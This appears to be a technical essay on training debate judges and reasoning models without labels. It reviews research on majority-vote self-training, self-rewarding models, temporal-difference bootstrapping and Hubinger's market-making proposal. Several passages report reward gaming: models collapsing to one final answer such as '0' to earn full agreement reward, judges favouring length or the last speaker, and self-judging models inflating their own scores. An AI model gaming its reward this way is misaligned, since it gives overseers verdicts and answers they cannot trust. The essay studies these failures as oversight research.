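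Other-play discourages codes that depend on arbitrary labels. Swapping the colours throughout a game of Hanabi changes nothing important, so during training the colours are randomly relabelled for each agent separately. A code that gives blue a special meaning fails when the partner sees blue as red. In a simpler game, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but separately trained pairs settle on different ones. Other-play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can identify without agreeing beforehand.

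Relabelling would also defeat the last-speaker judge in debates where the speeches can appear in either order. If each copy saw a random order, two last-speaker copies would agree half the time and their corrected score would be 0. But a developer can't randomize the order when one speech is a rebuttal, because it has to come after the speech it answers. Nor can a developer change the length or confidence of a speech without changing what the judge is supposed to assess. Random ordering wouldn't affect the reversed judge, because it responds to the arguments wherever they appear.

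Training the agents to predict whether each card was playable, discardable or unknown helped even more than relabelling did on its own. A card's status depends on the actual state of the game, and Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to decisions based on this grounded information. The card predictions act as an anchor, in the sense used for judges.

They also recruited 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with each of two agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent, which had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Two judges trained separately from the same model could likewise agree with each other for reasons that outsiders would not recognise as good judgment.

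Avoiding conventions can lower the score that training measures. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trained agents that read no hidden meaning into their partners' moves. In three-player Hanabi, they scored 20.52 with the partners they trained with and 20.41 with separately trained ones. Other-play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. A developer who saw only the scores with familiar partners would choose the other-play agents, which do worse with strangers. Still, Hanabi agents have to play the right cards to score at all, so even their strangest codes carry true information, whereas copies of a judge can earn full marks for agreement by using a code that carries none.

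### When the truth is the focal point

A defender of agreement training could reply that the truth is a focal point. When one debater claims that 9 is prime and the other divides it by 3, every copy can see who is right without coordinating. Many false verdicts are possible across a large set of debates, and copies that read the arguments independently have no obvious reason to choose the same ones.

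This is a good reply when the starting model reads debates well and does not yet rely much on anything else. Suppose each copy follows the last speaker with probability f in each debate, and otherwise follows the sounder argument. With the correction, a verdict based on the sounder argument gets an average reward of 0.32(1 − f), because it matches last-speaker verdicts only by chance. A verdict based on the last speaker gets 0.5f, so the two rewards are equal when f is 0.39. A method that reinforces the rule with the higher average reward therefore moves the judge towards the arguments when f is below 0.39, even though a judge that always followed the last speaker would get more reward, and towards following the last speaker when f is above 0.39.

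The tipping point falls quickly as debates become harder:

| Accuracy when following the arguments | Corrected score from the arguments alone | Use of the cue at which it starts to pay better |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.48 | 49% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 39% |
| 75% | 0.125 | 20% |
| 60% | 0.02 | 4% |

The truth is therefore a stable focal point mainly in debates that the judge could already settle. If the judge reads the debate correctly only 60% of the time, relying on the cue in one verdict out of 20 is enough for training to shift it toward the cue. Debaters will also push the judge in that direction if they can control the cue, as they can with length.

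These figures assume that copies make independent mistakes, which is unlikely for copies of one model. If the copies misread the same tenth of the debates in the same way, they agree every time and their corrected score rises from 0.32 to 0.50, while accuracy stays at 90%. The tipping point rises to 50%, so the judge is better protected against the last-speaker cue, but the reward reinforces its mistakes as strongly as its correct verdicts. Using different models helps only if their mistakes differ, and the three model families in Zhou's experiments often accepted the same wrong answers.

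The experiments by Wen and colleagues fit the same pattern, since coherence recovered concepts that the pretrained model already understood but not an arbitrary preference about poems. Rewarding agreement can make a judge more consistent in applying what it already knows, which may also explain why models improve when trained on their own majority votes. For debates that require knowledge the judge lacks, Gao and colleagues propose spot-checking some reports against trusted evaluations.

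## Experiments that trained models on their own majority votes

Most of the evidence on agreement rewards comes from models that answer questions. Since 2025, researchers have sampled several answers from a model, treated the most common one as correct and trained the model to give it. These models solved mathematics and science problems rather than judging debates, but their majority-vote reward works like the uncorrected agreement reward for copies of a judge. Mathematics problems also have true answers, which researchers can keep out of training and use to check the results.

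### One training step

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) helped to popularise the method. A typical step looks like this:

```
for each problem in the batch:
    samples  = n answers from the current model
    majority = most common final answer among the samples
    reward   = 1 for each sample that ends in the majority answer, else 0
    push     = reward − average reward for this problem
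update the weights: samples with a positive push become more likely,
                    samples with a negative push less likely
```

Suppose a model samples 16 solutions to a problem, of which ten end in 12, four in 15 and two in 20. Samples that match the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 10/16, or 0.625. Training weights each sample by its reward minus this average, which is 0.375 for the samples that end in 12 and −0.625 for the others. If the right answer is 15, this step makes it less likely. If all 16 samples ended in 12, every weight would be zero, and the problem would have no further effect on training.

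Training a model on its own majority votes can help because the majority answer is usually right more often than a single attempt. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that on the hardest problems in the MATH-500 test set, Qwen3-4B-Base was right in 18.5% of single attempts, while the majority of 64 attempts was right on 50.3% of the problems. A model could therefore improve a great deal just by learning to give its majority answer on the first attempt. It is less clear whether it can also learn to solve the problems on which its majority is wrong.

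### Why majorities harden

For a single problem, the mathematics says that it can't. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, consider a model that maximises its majority-vote reward minus a penalty for moving away from its current answer probabilities. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. If the majority answer starts with probability p and the model optimises fully against that one vote, the new probability is

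```
new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)
```

Every solution that ends in the majority answer becomes e^(1/β) times as likely relative to every solution that doesn't. With β = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 35% of the time, and spreads the rest over many rare answers:

| | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
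|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After one round | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| After two rounds | 0.97 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The correct answer started only five percentage points behind and almost disappeared after two rounds. If it had started five points ahead, the same arithmetic would have made the model almost always right. He and colleagues call this process sharpening because it exaggerates the model's existing preferences.

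They prove that if the rounds continue, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1. With full optimisation, the gap between that probability and 1 is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, which is 0.135 here. Real training takes one partial step per vote, so the gap closes more slowly. The relative probabilities of solutions that reach the majority answer don't change, so the model doesn't learn to prefer the better-reasoned ones.

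The proof assumes that every update makes at least some minimum progress and that the majority answer never changes. The second assumption holds when there are enough samples, but a close contest can require a very large number. In the example above, the correct answer would win outright in about 36% of votes with eight samples each, the number He and colleagues normally used, and in about 3% of votes with 1,024 samples each. With small samples, luck in the first few rounds can therefore decide which answer the model ends up with.

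He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose at each of the first ten steps. On one problem it rose from 13% to 39% in ten steps and to 99.8% in fifty. However, their default training runs omitted the penalty in the formula, so β explains the direction of the change better than its speed. Adding a small penalty delayed the collapse described below by only about 40 steps.

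### Early gains, then one answer for everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) ran one of the first long tests of training a model on its own majority votes. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 samples for each. The three training sets were 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 from past years of the AIME competition, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set. For comparison, they trained the same model on the true answers. They tested both versions on competition problems from outside the training sets.

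On MATH and AIME, majority-vote training did about as well as training on true answers. On DAPO it also kept pace at first, but its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with true answers, and then fell sharply. The model trained on true answers kept improving slowly. Majority-vote training on MATH for more than two passes through the data led to a similar fall. On all three datasets, its best accuracy was roughly double that of the starting model.

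The majority-vote reward showed no sign of trouble before accuracy collapsed. It jumped at about the time of the collapse, as did a measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem.

A model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum possible reward, because it agrees with itself on every problem, including those it can't solve. Sharpening alone would have made the model more certain of a separate answer to each problem, but the collapsed model had learned one rule that earned the reward on all of them, much like a judge that always rules for side A.

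Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with the majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, every sample they show ended in the answer 0. In one sample, the model correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in another it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both times it then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

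After the collapse, the model still had the knowledge to do the science, but its answers no longer followed from its reasoning, because the reward depended only on the answer. A judge trained for agreement could likewise write a sensible analysis of a debate and then give a verdict that doesn't follow from it.

### Three ways to delay the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, and each uses a different source of information.

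The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. The researchers held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, with the true answers, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the small sample was enough to choose when to stop. This method still needs outside labels, although the model never trains on them.

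Their second remedy was to sample the starting model's answers once, store the majority answer for each problem and train against those fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated votes. As with labels from a frozen judge, the wrong labels remain, but training can't add more.

They also tried training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems. This postponed the collapse long enough for the model to keep improving over three passes through the data, and it reached accuracy comparable to training on the true answers to the whole set. This worked whether they chose the easy problems by how often the starting model was right, which requires labels, or by how large its majority was, which doesn't.

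Choosing cases by the size of the majority assumes that a model which agrees with itself is usually right. That assumption held well enough for this model on these problems. It would fail badly for the last-speaker judge, which agrees with itself on every debate, so the filter would keep them all.

### How general is the collapse?

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and looked for settings that would prevent the collapse on the DAPO problems. They varied the randomness of the samples, the number of samples per vote, the size of each update and the strength of the penalty. Almost every setting led to decline. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps (about four passes through the data).

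Larger votes made the model collapse sooner. With 32 samples per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, but with eight or fewer it lasted a full pass through the training data. A larger vote gives a better estimate of what the model believes, but training on it also pulls the model more strongly towards that belief. A developer who polls more copies of a judge to get a more reliable label could run into the same effect.

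Among rewards based on the model's own confidence, majority voting was one of the slowest to fail. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, because every added word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

To see how training changes answers to individual problems, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 problems, one at a time. They rewarded confident answers instead of majority answers, but their theory predicts sharpening in both cases. On 22 problems, the model only became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two of the others and from right to wrong on one.

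Stability also depended on the number of training problems. The model stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Repeated runs with 32 and 512 problems gave the same results every time. He and colleagues suspect that a model can become certain about a few dozen problems through small, local changes, whereas agreement on thousands of problems requires a change in its general behaviour. Shafayat and colleagues also saw stability when they trained on the 30 problems of a single test. Their related explanation is that the model soon agrees with itself on all 30, so every push becomes zero and training in effect stops.

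He and colleagues trained a model on its own majority answers to 32 problems, almost all of which it got wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct and the model was more certain of its mistakes, but its accuracy on two sets of competition problems had risen. In a similar test, the model was trained on one problem at a time, and its favoured answers to these problems were mostly wrong. This training changed its answers to two other problems from wrong to right. Those were the same two problems on which the model had corrected itself when trained on them directly, so it was probably already close to the right answers. Even so, a theory that treats each problem separately cannot explain how training on one problem improves the answers to another.

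### What the starting model contributes

The timing of the collapse depends heavily on the model. When He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on majority votes, its rewards had almost stopped matching the true answers by step 40. For a version of Qwen that had already learned from worked reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout. The researchers propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training on true answers, and the two measures were closely related across seven models. As written, the test needs the true answers, because it defines collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match rewards based on those answers, although the researchers describe it as needing no labels.

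Rahman and colleagues found that majority-vote rewards were even less successful across models. Only the Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining kept its gains in both mathematics and science. Ordinary Qwen models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed or collapsed.

They then tested whether additional training beforehand would let a weak model improve from majority-vote training. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. Majority-vote training then produced substantial gains. It did not when the fine-tuning used only the final solutions to the same problems, even after the training on mathematical text.

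This preparation gave the model a lot of outside information. Rahman and colleagues kept only the reasoning examples whose final answers were correct, so the model had learned from tens of thousands of checked answers before the label-free stage began. The majority-vote reward could then reflect that knowledge.

### The case that wrong votes cancel

Wilson and colleagues present the strongest argument against the pessimistic reading. They point out that training adds up the updates from a whole batch of problems, often 100 or more, and applies the total to weights that all the problems share. Wrong labels therefore matter only if their effects don't cancel out in that total.

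If 100 wrong labels each push the weights one unit off course in unrelated directions, the pushes largely cancel and add up to about 10 units, the square root of 100. If they all push in the same direction, the total is 100 units. The useful part of the update comes from skills that many problems share, so it grows almost in proportion to the batch size. In a large enough batch, it far outweighs errors in unrelated directions, so the number of wrong labels matters much less than whether their errors share a direction.

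Wilson and colleagues tested this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded how each sampled answer would change the weights, which let them calculate the update the same samples would produce using either majority votes or true answers. They compared the directions of these updates by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

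Two updates from true answers differ if they come from different problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base, their cosine was 0.606. When one of the two updates came from majority votes instead, the cosine was 0.600, so the switch made almost no difference. After correcting for the noise of using a limited number of problems, Wilson and colleagues estimated that the cosine between majority-vote and true-answer updates was 0.997 to 1.013 across the five models. (A true cosine can't exceed 1, but an estimate can.) On average, the wrong votes did not turn the update away from the true-answer one.

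They also found that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of the problems used in the comparison. By their estimate, the majority-vote update still raised the model's chance of answering correctly on 82% of those problems, because the effect of the other problems outweighed that of the wrong label.

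Their most useful experiment for judge designers tests whether the pattern of errors in the rewards matters apart from their number. They took correct rewards for answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and reversed some of them. In one version they chose the answers at random. In the other they reversed the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true-answer update.

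| Share of rewards reversed | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If a share ε of the rewards is reversed at random, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the true one, so with 30% reversed it points the same way but is 40% as large. (The figure of 1.04 is the least reliable in the table, because the noise there was too great for Wilson and colleagues to give an interval.) When the same number of errors is chosen by length, the update points slightly away from the true direction.

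Rahman and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels gave partly similar results. They replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer to the same problem. When up to 30% of the labels were wrong, most models did nearly as well as with correct labels, and Qwen models withstood 70% in mathematics and science. Llama models, and Qwen models on unfamiliar graph problems, deteriorated when 50% or more of the labels were wrong. Unlike majority votes, these labels stayed fixed during training.

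### Agreement at each step and collapse over time

Wilson and colleagues found that majority votes push training in the right direction, but they measured single steps of short runs, which partly explains why other studies still saw collapse. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps and reported results at step 20, long before the collapses that Shafayat and colleagues and He and colleagues observed. They claim only that the equivalence is local.

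After only 20 steps, the share of MATH-500 problems on which the majority of 64 answers was right had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with training on true answers. The gains in single-attempt accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 and 26.2 percentage points respectively. This roughly fits the sharpening explanation, in which a model trained on its own votes mostly learns to give its majority answer on the first attempt.

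But of the 66 hardest test problems on which the starting model's majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority by step 20. Only three of the 68 majorities that had been right became wrong. Random variation between samples would turn about 7% of the wrong majorities right, compared with the 20% observed. The model trained on none of these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others. The theorem by He and colleagues holds for a single problem trained alone, but it doesn't account for this transfer between problems.

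The errors at different steps also pointed in slightly more similar directions than chance would produce. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between these errors was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true-answer updates. Errors that share even a weak direction add up over hundreds of steps, while unrelated errors mostly cancel. Nine steps are too few to show whether this drift grows into the later collapse.

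Shared errors may nevertheless explain the collapse. Early in training, a model makes different mistakes on different problems, such as writing 17 instead of 71 on one and dropping a minus sign on another. Once it begins to answer 0 too often, the wrong votes on many problems all favour 0. Their effects on training then add up, and even a very large batch does not cancel them. Wilson and colleagues did not measure a collapsed model, so this remains a conjecture, but it would reconcile their results with the others.

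Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels from the starting model worked about as well as updated votes. But Wilson and colleagues found that, at step 20, fixed labels delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current votes, although the two sets of labels were almost equally accurate. Fixed labels may slow learning early on and prevent collapse later, in which case the better choice depends on how long training lasts. Nobody appears to have tested both over a long run with the same model.

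### Models trained on their own judgments

None of these experiments trained a judge. The best-known line of work that comes closer began with *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a single model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, both write responses and score them out of five. They trained it to prefer its highest-scored response to each request over its lowest-scored one, then repeated the process with the updated model. Its writing improved, and so did its judging, whose agreement with human rankings of pairs of responses rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over two rounds.

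The model was first trained on about 1,600 judging examples based on human rankings. Before that training, its agreement with people was 65.1%, so the human labels accounted for far more of the improvement than the self-rewarding rounds did. Those rounds trained the model to write preferred responses, and its judging changed only because both tasks used the same weights. Its responses also became more than twice as long, which is a reason for caution about letting a model judge its own responses.

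*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a model's judging directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote several judgments of the same response, compared them in pairs to decide which was better, and was then trained to prefer the winners. This training signal was strictly self-referential, though again the model had first learned to judge from human rankings. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model compares responses, its length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%.

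When the model compared two judgments, it increasingly preferred the one that gave the higher score, and training on those preferences moved its scores towards the maximum. Wu and colleagues trained the judging skill in only the first two of four rounds. A preference for high scores is the kind of shared error that Wilson and colleagues warn about, since it pushes every judgment the same way regardless of the response. It is also the nearest thing in this literature to a judge settling on a convention.

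Later work has mostly tried to make the self-generated labels more stable. *CREAM* (2025) reports that the gains from self-rewarding can fade after a few rounds in models of about 7 billion parameters, and suggests that accumulating errors in the scores may be the cause. It gives less weight to preferences when the current model and the previous one rank the responses differently. That would help with unstable verdicts but would not catch a bias that both versions share. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses a different problem, that the best and worst responses become too similar to teach the model anything. It takes the rejected responses from the original model, so each label depends partly on the order in which the responses were produced. *J-Zero* takes the same idea further.

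In a 2026 study by He and colleagues, a model wrote solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions and trained on its verdicts of correct or incorrect. After about 200 steps, the share of its verdicts that were right fell as the model found wrong answers that its own checks accepted. That share then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. The method did much better than rewarding the model for confidence.

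He and colleagues count this as an external reward, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. But the verdicts still came from the model, and their accuracy depended on arithmetic it had learned in pretraining. The base 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, improving from just above 60% to over 80%. Self-judging therefore worked where the judge could reliably carry out the check, as it did when Zhou made a judge solve each problem before seeing the proposed answer. The model got no reward for judging well, so this experiment also leaves open what would happen to a judge trained to agree with itself.

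### What carries over to debate judges

A good starting judge may gain something from training on its own majority votes. If copies of the judge misread debates in unrelated ways, voting removes many of their mistakes, and training can teach a single copy to give the majority verdict without a vote. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining wrong majority verdicts would do little damage at first, and that training on some debates could even correct verdicts on others.

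A debate judge's mistakes are probably more alike than a model's mistakes in mathematics. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, but a judge can be wrong only by choosing the other side. Its mistakes also share reasons, such as a longer speech, a confident tone or the last word, which are present in every debate.

Suppose the correct side gives the longer speech in exactly 50 of 100 debates, and two judges each get 70 debates right by majority vote. The first judge's 30 mistakes are unrelated to length: 15 are in debates where the correct side spoke longer and 15 in debates where it spoke less. Its majority vote goes to the longer speech 50 times, which matches the true verdicts. The second judge makes all 30 mistakes in debates where the wrong side spoke longer, so its majority vote goes to the longer speech 80 times. Both sets of labels are 70% accurate, but only training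 on the second set teaches the judge to reward length. A judge's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict the effect of training on its votes.

Wilson and colleagues also tested a learned reward model, which scores responses much as a judge would, and the result tempers this worry. The reward model's errors shared a direction across problems far more than the majority votes' errors did, yet the corrected cosine between its update and the true-answer update was 0.982. So a reasonably good judge whose errors share a direction can still push an answering model in nearly the right direction at the start of training. But this reward model had learned from outside preference data, and the measurement came before the answering model could exploit it.

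Debaters would learn to exploit whatever sways the judge, so its wrong votes would come to err in the same direction even if they had not before. Training on small, fixed sets kept He and colleagues' models stable, but debate training constantly supplies new transcripts from debaters that keep adapting.

A judge also has to change less to collapse into always giving the same answer, because it has only two possible verdicts. The science model had to learn to answer 0 to hundreds of unrelated problems, while a judge that already picks side A in half its debates only has to start picking it in the other half, unless the reward includes Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction.

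No published experiment appears to have trained a debate judge on its own majority votes while debaters trained against it. The studies of models that answer questions suggest that such a judge might look better for the first few hundred steps, and that its agreement with itself would keep rising after its accuracy began to fall.

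## Training the judge to predict its own later verdicts

A judge that has read a whole debate should usually know more than it did after the opening speeches. A developer without labels could therefore train the judge's early verdicts to match its later ones, or train the current judge to match the one produced by another round of training. Both methods use a bootstrapped target, which is taken from the learner's own later estimate instead of an observed result. Reinforcement learning researchers have used such targets since the 1980s. The evidence below comes from their work and from experiments on prompted language models and image networks, none of which trained a debate judge.

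### Why learning from later estimates normally works

Suppose a program forecasts who will win a game of Go. *Truncating Temporal Differences* describes the traditional way to train it, which is to wait for the result and then move every forecast towards it. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, doesn't wait. After each move it adjusts the previous forecast towards the new one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplest version:

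```
new V(now) = V(now) + α × [reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)]
```

V is the forecast, α is the step size, and γ is a discount of at most 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In Go, the reward is 0 until the game ends and 1 for a win. If the program's forecast for its last position is 0.7 and it then wins, the program raises that forecast. In later games, the higher forecast raises the one for the position before it, and so on back towards the opening.

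*Temporal-Difference Networks* (2015) calls this "learning a guess from a guess". The guesses improve because the last one in the chain learns from an observed result. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), the estimates are proven to converge to the true values, meaning the total reward the program can expect, given suitable step sizes and unlimited data. They can therefore converge even if the reward is a poor measure of the intended goal.

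Later estimates can be better targets than the result, because a single result is partly luck. *Learning to Predict Independent of Span* (2015) argues that a learner shouldn't completely ignore an expert's forecast in favour of one random outcome, and describes a target that averages the two.

### Removing the result

In a debate without an answer key, no observed result follows the judge's last verdict. Suppose the judge puts the probability that Alice is right at 0.2 after the first turn, 0.5 after the second and 0.9 after the third. Each round of training moves the first verdict halfway to the second and the second halfway to the third. The table compares this with training that also moves the third verdict halfway to an outside label, which is 0 here because Bob is right.

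| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting verdicts | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| No label, after 3 passes | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| No label, after 10 passes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| With the label, after 3 passes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| With the label, after 10 passes | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Without the label, all three verdicts become 0.9 because the last one started there. If it had started at 0.1, they would all have become 0.1. With the label, only the third verdict is corrected directly, but that is enough to determine all three. The first verdict rises before it falls because the correction has to reach it through the other two.

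Real debates can continue in many ways from the same opening. If half the continuations end with a verdict of 0.9 and half with 0.3, training moves the first verdict towards 0.6. In general, it pushes each verdict to equal the expected later verdict. A judge that always gives 0.5 meets this condition, as does one that always gives 0.8. So does a judge whose final verdict is 1 if the transcript has an even number of words and 0 if it has an odd number, provided its earlier verdicts equal the chance of an even number. The condition determines the earlier verdicts once the rule for the final verdict is set, but it allows any such rule, so the reversal argument applies here too.

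Some versions of the method also favour judges whose verdicts never change during the debate. The last-speaker judge again gets a perfect score, because the speaking order is available to it before the debate begins. A judge that learns from the arguments might start at 0.5 and end at 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. Its average change is zero, as the condition requires, but its average squared change is 0.16. If the developer penalises squared changes and lets training adjust both verdicts, the judge can reduce the penalty by ignoring everything after the opening. Holding the later verdict fixed as a target removes that direct incentive.

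### Why discounting leads to zero

If there is no reward, discounting with γ below 1 rules out a constant verdict of 0.9, but the only constant verdict that still satisfies the equation is zero. If γ is 0.9, for example, each verdict has to be 0.9 times the next. A judge that always learns from a later version of itself has no final verdict to stop its verdicts from shrinking, so 0.9 becomes 0.81, then 0.73, and about 0.11 after 20 rounds.

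Temporal-difference learning estimates expected reward, so zero is the correct answer for a system that never gives a reward. As a verdict on the debate, though, zero is arbitrary. If the number is Alice's probability of being right, the judge ends up certain that Bob is right, but the same training would have made it certain that Alice is right if the developer had recorded Bob's probability instead.

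### Instability is a different problem

Bootstrapping is also known for being unstable, and a developer who fixes the instability could wrongly think this also makes up for the missing truth. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* give an example by Leemon Baird that separates the two problems. It has seven states and a reward that is always zero, so the true value of every state is zero. The program estimates these values from eight adjustable weights, and setting all the weights to zero would make every estimate correct. Yet with a discount of 0.99, the weights grow without limit for any positive step size, even if the program updates every state at once and uses exact averages instead of random samples.

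A smaller example in the slides shows the mechanism. One state has an estimated value of w and always leads to a second state with an estimated value of 2w. If w is 10, the second estimate is 20, so training the first estimate toward the second with a step size of 0.1 raises w to nearly 11. That also raises the second estimate to nearly 22, so the next update raises w to about 12.1, and the error keeps growing with each update.

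This behaviour arises when estimates share weights, targets are bootstrapped, and the program trains on states in different proportions from those in which they occur. Removing any one of these conditions prevents it. If the program also updated the second state each time it visited that state, the lack of reward there would pull w back down. In Baird's example, updating states as often as the program would visit them restores convergence.

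A debate judge could combine all three by training mostly on opening turns. Suppose its log-odds in favour of Alice are w after the first turn and 2w after the second, because more argument makes it more confident. If w is 0.1, its verdicts are 0.52 and 0.55. Training only the first verdict to match the second raises w, which raises both verdicts. They can't go above 1, so they approach certainty instead of growing without limit. If w had started at −0.1, the judge would have approached certainty in the opposite answer.

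Developers often stabilise bootstrapping with a target network, a copy of the model that supplies the targets and changes more slowly. In the example with w and 2w, a discount of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, w grows from 10 to about 1,070 in 50 updates. If a fixed copy of w supplies the targets for those 50 updates, w reaches only about 20. But refreshing the copy starts the process again from 20, and after ten refreshes w is about 9,000. The copy delays the drift but doesn't change its direction. Never refreshing it would stop the drift, but the judge would then be learning from fixed labels supplied by the starting model, including any mistaken ones.

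In Baird's example, the reward determines the right answer, but training fails to reach it. In the three-turn debate, training converges smoothly to 0.9 whether or not Alice is right, so a developer who sees a smooth loss curve can rule out the failure in Baird's example but can't rule out that the judge has converged to a wrong answer.

### Predicting what a person will conclude

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training a model, here called the forecaster, to predict how likely a person will think a claim is after reading arguments about it. A second model, the arguer, writes whatever argument will change that prediction most. The forecaster reads the argument and predicts again, and the two continue until the prediction stops changing. The person then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, which becomes the training target for each of the forecaster's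 predictions. After training, the developer discards the arguer and uses the forecaster to answer questions.

The name comes from prediction markets. The forecaster's prediction is like the market price, and the arguer is like a trader who profits by moving it. If no argument can move the prediction further, it should equal what the person would believe after hearing every argument that matters.

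The arguer must be myopic, meaning that it cares only about the effect of its next argument. Suppose its reward is the size of each change in the forecast. Moving the forecast from 0.2 to 0.9 earns 0.7, but an arguer that plans ahead could move it to 0.9, back to 0.2 and up again, earning 2.1. Hubinger mentions a related objection to Katja Grace's earlier idea of paying a liar for changing the buyer's mind. The objection is that a liar who plans ahead can earn more by releasing the truth in tiny pieces.

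The person plays the same role as the outside label in the three-turn example. If the forecaster predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the person ends at 0.3, training moves all three predictions towards 0.3. The forecaster therefore learns to predict what the person will believe, which may be false. Hubinger acknowledges that the person may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and hopes that cross-examining the arguer will help.

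If the forecaster also replaced the person, its own last prediction would become the target. A forecaster that always predicted 0.9 would then match the target every time. The arguer could never change its prediction, so the procedure would stop almost immediately. If a person gave the final verdict, that forecaster would lose score whenever the person reached a different conclusion. A separate frozen model could replace the person and still supply an independent target, but the target would then depend on that model's knowledge.

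### The dispute about coin flips

A commenter on the post doubted that training would converge to the truth even with a person at the end. In the commenter's example, the question is how many of N coins landed heads. Both models can see every coin, but the person can look at only one at a time and estimates the total as the number of heads seen so far plus half the number of unseen coins.

With 100 coins, the person starts with an estimate of 50 heads. Each head the arguer reveals adds 0.5 to the estimate, and each tail subtracts 0.5. If 60 coins landed heads and there is time to reveal only ten, the person's final estimate is between 45 and 55. A forecaster that predicts this estimate perfectly would therefore never answer 60.

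The reader's main objection was that the arguer would earn nothing if the forecaster gave the right answer immediately and never changed it. The arguer could earn something at each step by sometimes revealing a coin and sometimes revealing nothing, which would keep the forecaster unsure of what the person would see. Hubinger objected that this strategy isn't myopic. The reader disagreed, arguing that revealing coins at random earns more at every step, so even a myopic arguer would prefer it. Hubinger then explained that he meant a stricter kind of myopia, in which the arguer takes the forecaster as it is and chooses the best single argument. An arguer that considers how its strategy has shaped the forecaster's training isn't myopic in this sense, because it is planning beyond the next argument.

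Suppose a single coin has landed heads, and the arguer has one argument to make and always reveals the coin, so the forecaster has learned to predict 1 from the start. If the arguer stays silent, the person will say 0.5. If the forecaster still predicts 1 after the silence, the arguer has no reason to stay silent, and the arrangement is stable. But if the forecaster correctly lowers its prediction to 0.5, it rewards the silence, even if the arguer is completely myopic. Training usually includes some random variation, so the forecaster would probably see a few silences and learn to predict 0.5 after them. The reader's objection therefore seems stronger in this small case.

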